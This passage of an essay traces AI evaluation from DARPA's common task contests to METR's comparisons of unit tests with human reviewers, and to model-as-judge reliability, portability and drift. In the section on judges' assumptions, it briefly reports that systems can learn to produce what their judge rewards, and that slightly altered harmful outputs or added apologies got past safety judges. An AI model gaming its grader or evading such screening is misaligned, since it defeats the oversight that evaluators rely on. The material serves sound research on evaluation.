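DARPA still wanted machines that could understand speech, but it needed protection against another round of promises. According to Koch and Peterson, the programme manager Allen Sears proposed a contest in 1985 that would immediately show what the agency was getting for its money. Another manager, Charles Wayne, organised the first one in 1987. Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. Liberman credits Wayne, as does *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019), which adds that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. Wayne's own note from inside the agency, *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs*, stressed "objective performance evaluation".

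The procedure became known as the common task method. The sponsor picks a task and a rule for scoring it. It gives every team the same training data, such as recordings with correct transcripts, and holds back a second set of recordings. Each team then runs its system on the withheld recordings, and a neutral body scores the output automatically. In DARPA's programme, that body was the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory. Afterwards, every team, including the winner, has to explain its methods to the others.

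In speech recognition, the score was roughly the share of words a system transcribed correctly. If a caller says "show me the flights to Boston", a system that transcribes this as "show me a flight to Boston" gets four of the six words right. One that transcribes it as "show me the flights to Austin" scores higher, with five, although it would send the traveller to the wrong city. Researchers knew the measure was crude in this way, but people who disagreed about linguistics could still agree on the score.

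The withheld recordings mattered as much as the rule. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out the reasoning. For a system f and a test of n items, the measured error is

R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an item, f(xᵢ) is the system's answer, yᵢ is the answer in the key, and ℓ is a penalty, such as 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. R̂ is the average penalty on this test. A funder cares more about R(f), the average penalty to expect on new items. R̂ is a good estimate of R if the test items are independent of the system, drawn at random from the same population as the new items, and numerous enough. Withholding the recordings protects that independence. A program that only stored every training recording with its transcript would have an error of zero on those recordings and be useless on any others.

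Researchers had already tried most of this without a funder requiring it. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, describe how Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs collected 1,800 characters on punch cards by having 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits. Highleyman later offered to mail copies to anyone who paid for copying and postage. When he and Kamentsky tested one method on their data, it was only 19.6 percent accurate, though its inventors had reported 78.4 percent. One of the inventors then trained the method on the characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other ten, probably the first documented split of this kind.

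Scientific curiosity alone produced a shared test in the 1960s, but it didn't make shared tests the norm. They fell out of use during the 1970s and returned when DARPA tied funding to them. Similarly, French state engineers knew how to calculate the value of a bridge long before anyone made such calculations binding.

Two teams entered the 1987 contest. Carnegie Mellon used a system built on rules, and the company BBN used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from recordings how likely each sound is to follow another. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". BBN won narrowly, which could have been luck, but the next year five more teams took part and the statistical approach won easily. Experts had argued for years about which approach was better, and these two rounds, scored by a crude count of words, settled the question.

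### What researchers gained and what they gave up

Fixed metrics made comparison fair, and they also sped up research. In Liberman's account, researchers at first objected to a test twice a year, and one colleague complained that it was "like being in first grade again". They were soon testing themselves every hour, since the scoring was automatic and cost almost nothing. A researcher who gets a result within the hour can try a hundred small changes in the time a panel of experts would need to assess one.

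The tests also helped newcomers. According to an abstract for a 2011 talk (AAAS, 2011), DARPA's method began as a guard against fraud and turned out to lower the barriers to entry and speed up communication. Some groups took part without funding, just to have their systems measured and hear how the others worked. A student without a famous supervisor could now show a good score. Gururaja and colleagues count 715 people who published at the field's main venues in 1980 and 17,829 in 2022. Shared tests can't explain most of that growth, but a field that large could hardly have kept judging work by personal acquaintance. Some of the interviewees thought researchers had adopted shared tests, later called benchmarks, partly for this reason.

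Model rankings held up better than statisticians would have predicted. The standard advice is to keep a test set private, because researchers who keep adjusting their systems to the same items gradually lose the independence that makes the score meaningful. Machine learning researchers published their test sets online. Yet according to an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, models that did better on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, generally did better on other image collections too. Researchers also built a deliberately messy collection called ImageNot, retrained the main models on it, and got the same ranking. The accuracy figures didn't carry over, so a buyer could trust that model A was better than model B, but not that A would be right 90 percent of the time on the buyer's own photographs.

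In return, researchers let DARPA decide which problems mattered and how to divide them into tasks. Within a task, predictive accuracy gradually displaced other virtues. Koch and Peterson see a sign of this in the decline of the learning curve, a graph that plots accuracy against the number of training examples and so shows which methods learn well from little data. Early machine learning papers often included one, but later papers mostly replaced it with a table of accuracy scores, with the best score in bold. One researcher whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed described the immediate goal of a typical paper as getting "another 2%" and the bold entry in the table.

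Koch and Peterson argue that this helped produce a monoculture. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. In the 90,000 papers Koch and Peterson analysed, work on neural networks grew rapidly the following year, while work on rival methods stayed flat. They reason that if only the top score counts, a researcher's safest course is to improve the current winner slightly. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a related paper, adds that, in this account, the opacity of neural networks made it harder for researchers to assess them by anything except their scores.

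The tests were not the only reason researchers crowded into neural networks. Graphics chips and huge datasets arrived at the same time, and Koch and Peterson themselves attribute much of the shift to the large technology companies that could afford both. Nor is it obvious that researchers chose badly, since neural networks have produced almost everything that people now call AI. Some of the veterans who spoke to Gururaja and colleagues had the opposite complaint, that the demand for immediate scores had kept neural networks short of funding until about 2011. The two complaints are compatible because a fixed metric favours whatever scores well on it at the time, which meant other methods in 2005 and neural networks after 2012.

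The veterans disagreed about whether the exchange had been worth it. Some missed having a funder willing to back ideas that might fail. Others were glad to be rid of methods that people admired for their elegance but that didn't work. Nearly all thought benchmarks were no longer sufficient, though many still considered them necessary. Choice has narrowed in another way too. Researchers told AIhub that about a dozen institutions had created the datasets that account for at least half of all dataset use in machine learning.

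*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the benchmarks AI developers highlight work less as standard measurements than as flexible stories for positioning a product. Many are presented as measuring general knowledge or reasoning but mostly test mathematics and science. Even when the scoring is fixed, a company can choose which tests to mention in its own announcement. Wayne's contests had guarded against this by letting the sponsor choose the test.

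### The case for judges

The best argument for model judges is that much of what people now ask of AI has no answer key. A request for a polite email turning down a wedding invitation could have a thousand good answers, few of which would share many words with any reference answer. A fixed metric for this task has to measure a proxy, such as length or word overlap, which may not track quality. Before 2023 the alternative was to pay people to read the replies. A model judge can read them too, and can consider tact, clarity and honesty together. In Koch and Peterson's terms, this recovers the breadth of organic evaluation at the speed of formal evaluation, but not the years in which many independent people try out an idea and change their minds about it.

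Another argument for model judges is that systems outgrow fixed tests. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the best methods reach about 99.87 percent accuracy, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka. That is 13 mistakes in 10,000 images, and some of those 13 images may be illegible to anyone. Labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on occupied researchers for about 20 years, one interviewee told Gururaja and colleagues, while more recent benchmarks have lasted a few years or even months. With a model judge, evaluators can set open-ended tasks and compare two answers with each other, so there is no maximum score. But systems can outgrow a judge too. If both answers are better than anything the judge could write, it may be unable to tell which is better.

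Public tests can also leak, because developers train language models on enormous collections of web pages that may include the questions and answers. The Max Planck essay compares the result to preferring a weaker student who happened to cram for the exam. According to Baker (2026), in *Passing tests are not enough*, OpenAI argued in February 2026 that leaks and badly designed tests had made SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, a poor measure of the best models. Using a judge does little to fix leaks, because scores on leaked questions are just as misleading whether they are marked by a judge or against an answer key. DARPA's solution of fresh, withheld items works with either kind of scoring. The Max Planck essay also suggests training every model on the same practice material before the test, so that all are equally prepared. A judge helps mainly when writing the answers is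 the expensive part of making a fresh test.

The remaining complaint is that a system can pass a fixed test and still fail to give people what they need. This has been difficult to assess because someone has to score the same work twice, once with the fixed test and once on whether it meets people's needs.

### METR's comparison of tests and reviewers

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has made this comparison twice for software. Fixed metrics are harder to criticise in programming, because a unit test runs the code and its result doesn't depend on how the code is worded. If even unit tests miss something important, cruder metrics probably miss more.

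METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The model passed the developers' tests, which it had never seen, 38 percent of the time. The margin of error was 19 percentage points either way because there were so few tasks. METR's staff then read 15 of the model's submissions and judged that the project could not accept any of them as they stood, including the four that had passed every test.

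All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke the project's formatting rules and two had other quality problems. In one, the code didn't do its main job properly, and the tests had missed the fault. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the original developer had spent on the whole task.

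METR called this holistic scoring, but it was closer to a rubric. The reviewers marked five kinds of failure as present or absent and accepted a submission only if it had none. This rule is so strict that a submission with a 70 percent chance of being clean on each of five independent points would have only a 17 percent chance of being clean on all of them. The projects were also mature, with high standards, and the reviewers didn't maintain those projects. The result of none out of 15 is therefore good evidence that tests leave things out, but it can't be used to estimate reliably how much they leave out.

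The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), is much stronger. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes most of them as simple. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI regularly cite their scores on it, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR recruited four people who maintain three of the twelve projects and decide which changes to accept. They reviewed 296 changes written by five models released between 2024 and late 2025, covering 95 of the bugs. Nobody told them whether a person or a model had written each change.

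METR also slipped in 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. METR treated this as the best score anyone could expect and divided the models' acceptance rates by it, so a model with 34 percent of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50 percent. The models' acceptance rates were on average 35 percentage points lower than their scores on the automatic tests before this adjustment, and still 24 points lower after it. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

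| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 18, from two projects | 95, from three projects |
| Models | 1 | 5 |
| Reviewers | METR staff | 4 project maintainers |
| AI submissions reviewed | 15 | 296 |
| Result | 38% passed the tests; no reviewed submission was ready to use | Acceptance 24 points below the test score, after adjustment |

Some of these rejections were about style, and a user who only wants working code might not care. Others were for changes that broke something elsewhere in the project or didn't fix the bug, which are failures by any standard. The comparison was also unfair to the models in one way, since a human developer can read the comments on a rejected change and try again. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and all five are now well behind the best systems. In its data, test scores appeared to be rising faster than acceptance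 rates, by about 10 points a year. When METR kept only the models that had been the best of their time, the difference fell to about 4 points a year and was no longer statistically significant.

METR found little sign of the opposite error, in which tests reject a valid fix. The maintainers looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 bugs, and found this error for only one bug. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests of this kind can be too strict elsewhere, because developers write them to check one particular change and not every correct solution. But in METR's sample, failing the tests was good evidence of a bad change, which is a reason to keep them as a first filter. Since passing was only weak evidence of a good change, there is also reason to have a reviewer check the changes that pass.

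People did all the reviewing in METR's studies. The studies show that unit tests miss things experienced developers notice. They don't show whether a model judge would detect those things, a question METR raised in 2025 and left open. Answering it would require giving a judge the same 296 changes and comparing its verdicts with the maintainers'. Even a judge that matched these maintainers exactly would contradict the projects' own earlier decisions on about a third of the human-written fixes.

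### Four assumptions about judges

According to Chehbouni and colleagues, researchers first came to trust model judges because the judges' scores correlated with human ratings of generated text such as summaries. For chatbot answers, the MT-Bench study of 2023 found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another. This showed that a model could predict which of two answers people would prefer about as well as another person could. It didn't show that the preferred answer was correct, and GPT-4 is long out of date. In a more demanding test, the 2026 translation study by Popov and colleagues, whether the best judge equaled an expert still depended on the task. It beat a professional linguist at matching other linguists' error marks but lost at picking the better of two translations.

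Chehbouni and colleagues found four assumptions in the papers that recommend model judges: that judges can stand in for human judgment, evaluate capably, scale, and save money. They think researchers adopted judges before properly testing any of these assumptions.

The claim that judges save money is the safest. They concede that judges are generally cheaper than human labour, and Popov and colleagues' estimate that judges cost a twentieth as much is consistent with that. But they raise serious objections to how these savings come about, and worry about harms that the price doesn't reflect. They compare judges with Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where researchers hire people for small tasks. Researchers had also praised it as cheap and easy to scale, but the quality of its data declined over time despite attention checks and screening, and critics objected to its very low wages. Judges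 may now take even that income away from the same workers.

The assumption that judges scale holds for the number of verdicts they can produce quickly, but not for how much an evaluator can learn from them. Problems arise when developers use the same kind of model to generate training data, reward a system during training and then grade it. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work on "preference leakage", in which a judge favours a system because a related model produced that system's training data. A system can also learn to produce what its judge scores highly. More verdicts won't reveal either problem, because each one repeats the same error.

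How capable a judge is depends on the task. Kocmi and Federmann reasoned that a model that can translate may also be able to tell good translations from bad. This is plausible when the judge is strong, but less so as the systems under test approach or overtake it. Capable models can also ignore their instructions. In studies that Chehbouni and colleagues review, judges often applied a different definition of a criterion from the one they were given, and mixed up separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. Judges that screen for harmful content did worst. One team made small changes to harmful outputs and got judges to pass up to 100 percent of them as harmless, and another found that adding an apology could mislead a judge. Those tests used models that newer ones have overtaken, and an attacker's best result isn't typical, but they are a good reason to check each judge on its own task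 before relying on it.

The assumption that model judges can stand in for people is the hardest to assess, because researchers usually test it by comparing judges' ratings with human ratings, which have problems of their own. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation in text generation, which found that researchers defined their criteria inconsistently or not at all and often gave raters vague instructions. A judge that agrees with such ratings may not be measuring the quality the researchers meant to study. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that the correlation between a judge and human raters can look artificially high when the raters are unsure.

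Model judges seem to stand in for people fairly well on everyday preferences between two answers, but it is doubtful that they can do so at all on contested questions. Suppose a hundred people read a joke, and 60 find it offensive and 40 don't. A judge that calls it offensive every time is consistent and agrees with the majority, but its verdict alone doesn't show that the readers were divided.

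## Portability, or whether outsiders can use a score

A score is portable if people who know little about where it came from can still understand and use it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, building on Porter, explains in *The Limits of Data*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, why making information portable means losing some of it. Porter describes information as "communication with people who are unknown to one another". Strangers share no background, so anyone preparing information for them has to leave out whatever only an insider would understand.

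Nguyen gives every student essay a letter grade and several paragraphs of comments. The comments can refer to class conversations and respond to what the student is trying to do, so a future journalist gets more advice on prose. The grade leaves all of that out, so an admissions officer who has met neither teacher nor student can read it and average it with grades from other teachers. Nguyen takes another example from Porter's book. A "hide" of land was once the amount needed to support an average family, so an assessor had to know about the soil, the fish in the rivers and what happened in a drought. A number of acres doesn't show whether a family could live on the land, but a distant official can use it. Societies tended to switch from hides to acres as they centralised.

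Some things lose less than others when people turn them into numbers. *The Score*, a 99% Invisible episode on Nguyen's book, makes the point that everyone counts deaths the same way but there is no shared way to count mental health. Checking whether a program sorts a list correctly is more like counting deaths, and judging whether an email is tactful is more like counting mental health.

An evaluator can share an AI score's number, the procedure behind it, and the reasons for it, but outsiders often get some of these without the others. Anyone can repeat the number. Outsiders can use the procedure if they can apply it to new outputs and get the scores the original evaluator would have given. They have the reasons if they can see why an output got its score. Metrics and judges both produce numbers, so neither has an advantage there unless readers better understand what one of the numbers means.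 A metric's procedure should be easier for outsiders to use, since it is a rule anyone can run. A judge should give them more of the reasons, because it can write them out, while the only reason for a BLEU score is the arithmetic.

### How BLEU became portable

For its first sixteen years, BLEU was much less portable than it looked. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored one system's translations in twelve language directions after preparing the text in several common ways, such as splitting compounds so that "rich-text" becomes two words. Scores for the same translations differed by about 1 point on average on the usual 0–100 scale. The largest difference was 1.8 points, from 31.2 to 33.0 for German into English. Ignoring capital letters raised the top score to 34.2. Many published improvements were smaller than these differences.

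The number of references mattered even more. One system's English–Finnish score was 22.04 with one reference translation and 25.25 with two, because a second reference gives each word another chance to match. Readers could have allowed for these differences if they had known each paper's settings, but when Post checked seven well-cited papers, the settings were unclear in four, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Even the name of a test set could be ambiguous. The popular English–German set from 2014 existed in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences. Scores were repeated without the procedures used to calculate them, and few people noticed because everyone called them BLEU.

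Post's solution was a program called SacreBLEU, which downloads the test set, prepares the text in one standard way so that users never touch the references, and prints a short line recording every setting. Post followed the example of research on parsing, or working out the grammatical structure of sentences. Researchers there had compared scores safely for almost thirty years because they all used the same program, with a settings file that fixed choices such as whether to count punctuation.

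*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that in 2020 researchers were still copying BLEU scores from one another's papers and did not always use SacreBLEU. Those who did use it often left out the line that lists its settings.

Newer tests have the same problem. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) examined eight cybersecurity tests. On one set of questions, a model got 0.3 percent when its answers had to match the key exactly and 80.0 percent when they only had to begin correctly. On another test, GPT-5.4 also got 0.3 percent, because the test's program limited replies to five tokens (short pieces of text) and the company serving the model rejected any limit below 16. The program searched the error messages for answers and found a few letters that happened to match. With the limit raised to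 16, the score was 81.4 percent. Berriche and colleagues counted nine settings for each of the eight tests and couldn't reproduce 44 of the 72 from the documentation.

So a fixed rule doesn't make a score portable by itself. People also have to build a shared program, agree on its defaults and routinely report them. But a fixed rule does let people find out why scores differ. Post traced a 1.8-point difference to the handling of words and punctuation, and anyone who adopted the same handling got the same score.

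Berriche and colleagues' own solution includes a model judge. Their standard program uses one fixed model to compare each answer with the key, so an answer can count as correct even if it uses another name for the same thing. A judge limited to this task can make scores more comparable because it keeps irrelevant formatting differences from affecting them.

### The same answers under different judges

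Evaluators have increasingly checked their results by having other models judge the same outputs. Often the scores change but the ranking of the systems stays much the same. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 to judge descriptions of what parts of a neural network do. GPT-5.4 gave 0.59 to the system built on Claude and 0.48 to the one built on GPT-5.4, while Gemini gave them 0.68 and 0.58. Both judges put the Claude system ahead by about a tenth of a point. But if one paper reported only GPT-5.4's score for the Claude system (0.59) and another reported only Gemini's score for the GPT-5.4 system (0.58), a reader comparing them would think the systems were about equal, which is the same kind of mistake readers made with BLEU scores before SacreBLEU.

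Judges also use the same scale differently. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models marked solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models spread their marks across the scale, while Alibaba's Qwen models gave mostly marks near 10, so a 9 could be an excellent mark from one judge and an ordinary one from another. Changing the prompt for the GPT-OSS judges also changed the scale, but the rankings under different prompts had correlations above 0.9.

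Developers who compare judges tend to report reassuring results. Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues (2026), in *MedPsy*, needed to choose a large medical model whose answers would train their company's small ones. They tested three candidates on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with rubrics, using three models as judges. The same candidate won under every judge, by 6 to 12 points.

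Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares graders on a more contested quality. The test gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposite political sides, and a grader decides whether the model helped equally well with both. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main grader and repeated part of the grading with Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Sonnet agreed with GPT-5 on 92 percent of the pairs and with Opus on 94 percent. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent.

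These figures are a little less impressive than they look, because the six models passed about 90 percent of the pairs on average, and two graders that each passed 90 percent at random would already agree on 82 percent (0.9² + 0.1²). Anthropic also compared the overall scores each grader gave the models. For even-handedness, the correlation was above 0.99 between the two Claude graders and 0.86 between Sonnet and GPT-5. Four of the six models scored between 94 and 97 percent, so these correlations can't show which of those four is best. They do support Anthropic's broader conclusion that the results didn't depend strongly on the grader.

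GPT-5 and Claude disagreed most when judging Meta's Llama 4, and Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains why. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of responses in which one side got a real answer and the other only a remark that the issue was complex. Claude marked such pairs as failing. Both judges had the same written instructions but seem to have weighted parts of them differently.

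An independent study found much larger differences. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. Five models from three companies judged the same pairs of answers, all with the same prompt. Han and Kim then ranked the nine systems by each judge's verdicts and compared the result with the ranking from human votes. They measured the match with Kendall's τ:

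τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so a τ of 0.889 means the judge reversed two pairs, and a τ of zero means it reversed half.

| Judge | τ with the human ranking | Pairs reversed, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.889 | 2 |
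| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.667 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.167 | 15 |

Han and Kim preregistered a test of the common belief that judges rank systems well even when they misjudge single answers, which required a median τ above 0.8. The median was 0.667, so the belief failed the test. With only nine systems, τ alone can't show whether a judge differed from the voters systematically or at random. But Han and Kim also found that Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured their own company's systems more than the voters did. Voters can be wrong, and the larger Claude models may have disagreed with them partly for good reasons. Even so, a company that lost a contract because of GPT-6 Luna's ranking could truthfully reply that Haiku ranked the systems quite differently.

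A second judge gives outsiders only limited protection against the first one's mistakes. Human voters had a clear preference in 23 of the 33 pairs of systems that Han and Kim compared directly. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on the winner in all 23 and matched the voters in 22. Haiku and Luna clearly agreed on the winner in only eight and matched the voters in seven. Adding Haiku removed most of Luna's mistakes but left nearly two-thirds of the comparisons without an answer. Someone who sees only that two judges agree also can't tell whether the second has added any information. Han and Kim also describe an analysis by the Arena team in which twelve models judged 1,460 comparisons. Even when all twelve picked the same answer, the voter had picked it only 60.6 percent of the time, though each comparison had only one voter, and some of those voters probably had unusual tastes.

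Whether a ranking holds when the judge changes depends a lot on how far apart the systems are. *MeditronFO* (2026) trained several open models on medical material and had other models compare each model's answers to 516 questions with those of its standard version. Three judges gave the new version of the largest model win rates of 89.1, 84.5 and 90.1 percent. The same judges gave the new version of EuroLLM-9B, a small model, 50.5, 34.2 and 70.7 percent. Depending on the judge, a reader could call the EuroLLM-9B result a draw, a clear loss or a clear win.

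Portability also depends on the subject being tested. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tested marketing ideas, found that changing the judge often reordered the models. The judges' rankings typically correlated with those of human panels at 0.35 or less.

Fixed metrics can reorder systems just as badly. When Berriche and colleagues standardised their cybersecurity tests, nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one test. But two people who run SacreBLEU with the same settings get the same score, whereas Han and Kim's judges disagreed even with the same prompt. For judges, the equivalent of adopting SacreBLEU is to agree on one particular model, which only helps if outsiders can run it.

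### What outsiders lack when they can't run the judge

HealthBench shows that outsiders can closely repeat a judge's procedure. OpenAI published the grading prompt, the settings and thousands of answers that physicians had marked. It also sold access to the grader, GPT-4.1. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), outside researchers checked GPT-4.1 against the physicians on 3,000 of the marked answers and got an F1 score of .707, compared with the .709 OpenAI had reported. They then used the same prompt and settings to grade the medical summaries in Google's search results against 41,180 criteria. This is about as close a repetition as researchers ever got with BLEU.

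The procedure was harder to reuse in another country. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan, had physicians mark answers again in order to choose a grader by how well it matched their marks. The two physicians agreed on only 75.6 percent of the items with identical text. A judge that works in one setting needs a new check in the next, where the experts may not agree on the marks it should match.

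Proprietary models also limit what even paying customers can see. When Claude graded the political answers, Anthropic used the probability Claude assigned to each possible verdict instead of its written verdict, so it could set a cut-off at any level of confidence. GPT-5's probabilities weren't available, so Anthropic had to use GPT-5's written verdicts and couldn't match the cut-offs exactly. If one of the largest AI companies can't fully repeat its own procedure on a competitor's model, a small hospital or a journalist has little chance of doing better.

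If the company retires the judge, outsiders can still study its old verdicts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* is a public table of GPT-4's verdicts on 72 models' answers to 500 requests. Anyone can use these 36,000 verdicts to recalculate the averages or look for requests on which the weakest models did well. But a developer can't add a new model to the table without GPT-4. A later judge could score the model, but its scores might not be comparable to GPT-4's. To calculate a BLEU score, the developer would need only the reference texts and a laptop.

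Outsiders are worst off when only the developer can run the judge. They have a score and perhaps a description of how the developer got it, but they can't find out whether 9 is a high mark from this judge or how it would score the answers they care about. If the developer releases the answers that were judged, outsiders can at least score them with their own judge. Anthropic published its requests and its graders' prompts, so others can run the whole test with any grader they can get.

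Judges with downloadable weights avoid most of these problems. One of the judges in *MeditronFO* was Google's Gemma-4-31B, which anyone with suitable hardware can keep and run for as long as they like. The same is true of SacreBLEU, but nobody can trace Gemma's disagreement with another judge to a line in its settings. Still, Han and Kim dropped a planned judge with open weights because it would have meant opening an account with another hosting company.

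### Whether written verdicts can travel instead

The comparison so far has assumed that outsiders want a number. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) argues that they may no longer have to settle for one. It builds on the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's idea of thick description, which means describing an act together with the context that gives it meaning. People in the Trobriand Islands once crossed dangerous seas in small boats to trade necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. The trade would look pointless from a count of the goods, but a thick description would include the honour and social standing they brought. Until recently, only trained people could write or interpret such descriptions, so large institutions relied on numbers. Language models can do at least part of this work millions of times.

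If this is right, Nguyen's trade-off is less a law than a result of how much work reading and writing used to take. A model could add a paragraph to each of Nguyen's comments explaining the classroom conversation behind it, or rewrite them all for an admissions officer. In AI evaluation, this is the best reply to the complaint that judges make scores less portable. A judge's score may mean little to an outsider, but the judge can also explain the answer's strengths and faults in terms the outsider understands.

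A good explanation could preserve ambiguity that a label hides, as Japanese company statements show. Asked whether it will raise its dividend, a company may reply that it will consider the matter "positively". Literally, this is a weak commitment, but in Japanese business it can also be a polite way of promising nothing. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, had four models label 253 such exchanges under differently worded rubrics. When the rubric stressed practical over literal meaning, 27.5 percent of the answers that the official key called weak commitments became neutral. The rubrics also differed in length and examples, which may account for some of the change. A foreign investor who sees only the label can't tell that the reply has two readings, but a sentence explaining the polite formula would let the investor decide between them.

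But the investor has to believe that sentence. A written verdict usually mixes claims that readers can check with claims they have to take on trust. Suppose a judge marks down an email declining a wedding invitation because it gets the date wrong and sounds cold. Anyone with the email and the invitation can check the date, and the error is just as useful to know about if the judge's score was really based on something else. Readers can also decide for themselves whether the email sounds cold, but only if they have it. Otherwise they have to trust the judge, much as Nguyen's admissions officer would have to trust a stranger's praise for a student. Even readers who have the text may lack the knowledge to check the verdict. A patient can't easily tell whether a judge is right that a dose is dangerous for someone with weak kidneys. Outsiders can therefore use a written verdict without trusting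 the judge only where they can follow the argument for themselves, and they have to treat the rest as testimony.

Reading all the descriptions is also a problem. If GPT-4 had written a hundred words for every verdict in Stanford's table, there would be 3.6 million words to read. Nguyen's university has a box for notes beside each grade, but the notes are left out when the grades are added up. Kommers and colleagues suggest having a model write a coding scheme for each situation and apply it, for example by marking from 0 to 3 how strongly a post shows signs of distress. This makes the descriptions countable again, but readers then have to trust the model that coded them. Kommers and colleagues warn that such a system might appear to escape standardisation when it had only made it harder to see. They also think that good descriptions should leave room for several interpretations, which is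 hard to combine with a ranking that puts one system first.

Sampling partly solves this problem. A hospital that receives 10,000 written verdicts can pick 50 at random and have its own doctors check them against the answers. If they find no mistakes, the hospital can be 95 percent confident that the judge is wrong in fewer than about 6 percent of cases, since at that error rate a sample of 50 would contain at least one mistake about 95 percent of the time. The hospital doesn't have to trust the judge or the company behind it, but it does need the answers and a few hours of its doctors' time. Kommers and colleagues propose a similar check in which professional human coders work through a subset of the same material.

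## Drift, or what happens to scores when the judge changes

Drift is a change over time in what a score means while its name stays the same. A judge's scores from different years can be compared only if they still mean the same thing. If a dashboard still shows "pass rate" but a stricter model now decides what passes, the rate can fall even though the product is no worse.

A model judge's scores can change for four reasons unrelated to the system under test. The same model can give a different verdict when it scores the same output again. The company that serves the model can change it without renaming it. An evaluator can switch to another model. The people who write the rubric can change their minds about what they want. Random variation between runs isn't strictly drift, since it has no direction, but evaluators need to know how large it is before they attribute a changed score to anything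 else.

### Different verdicts from the same judge

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, had a model rank ten candidate solutions to arithmetic problems. At least 24 hours later, they resent the same 100 requests, byte for byte, under the same model name. The ranking changed in 22 cases, but the metadata returned with the replies showed no change.

Zhu and Zhang first called the 22 changes "overnight drift", then tested this by sending the same 100 requests five times a day on two days. Two runs on the same day typically gave identical rankings for 80.5 percent of the requests, and two runs on different days for 80.0 percent. These rates are nearly the same, so the 22 changes were ordinary variation between runs, not evidence of an update. Across four providers, same-day agreement ranged from 74 to 88 percent.

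For most purposes, the problem is less serious than these figures suggest. A ranking of ten counts as different even if only one pair of neighbours swaps places, and that was the only change in 11 of the 22 cases. The model picked the same best solution in 95 of the 100 requests and put 98.6 percent of all pairs in the same order. Zhu and Zhang say that their tasks were close to a worst case, because many solutions were almost tied.

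In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) measured what this variation does to a leaderboard. Four judges compared ten systems' answers with those of a fixed baseline ten times, with the judge version fixed and the temperature at zero. The chance that two runs gave different verdicts on the same comparison ranged from 0.13 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Arena-Hard test, it was 4.9 percent. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5 percent of those comparisons, but on the rest, two runs disagreed about 40 percent of the time.

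Most of this variation averaged out. No system went from beating the baseline overall to losing to it, and each judge ranked the same system first every time. But on Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in more than half of the pairs of runs. A company that averages 500 verdicts can mostly ignore the variation, unless it wants to know which of two close competitors is ahead.

### Updates behind the same name

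In Zhu and Zhang's tests, model names that included a date kept pointing to the same version, but a provider can redirect an undated name to a newer model. Even a dated name fixes only the model's weights. Zhu and Zhang cite a warning in Anthropic's documentation that changes to the surrounding infrastructure can still cause "minor differences in observable behavior".

Two of the four providers tested attach an identifier to each reply that is supposed to show which configuration produced it, but the identifiers were little help in predicting whether replies would agree. OpenAI's identifier took 19 different values in one day's tests, and replies with the same value agreed no more often than replies with different ones. DeepSeek's identifier stayed constant, but about 12 percent of the model's rankings still changed between runs.

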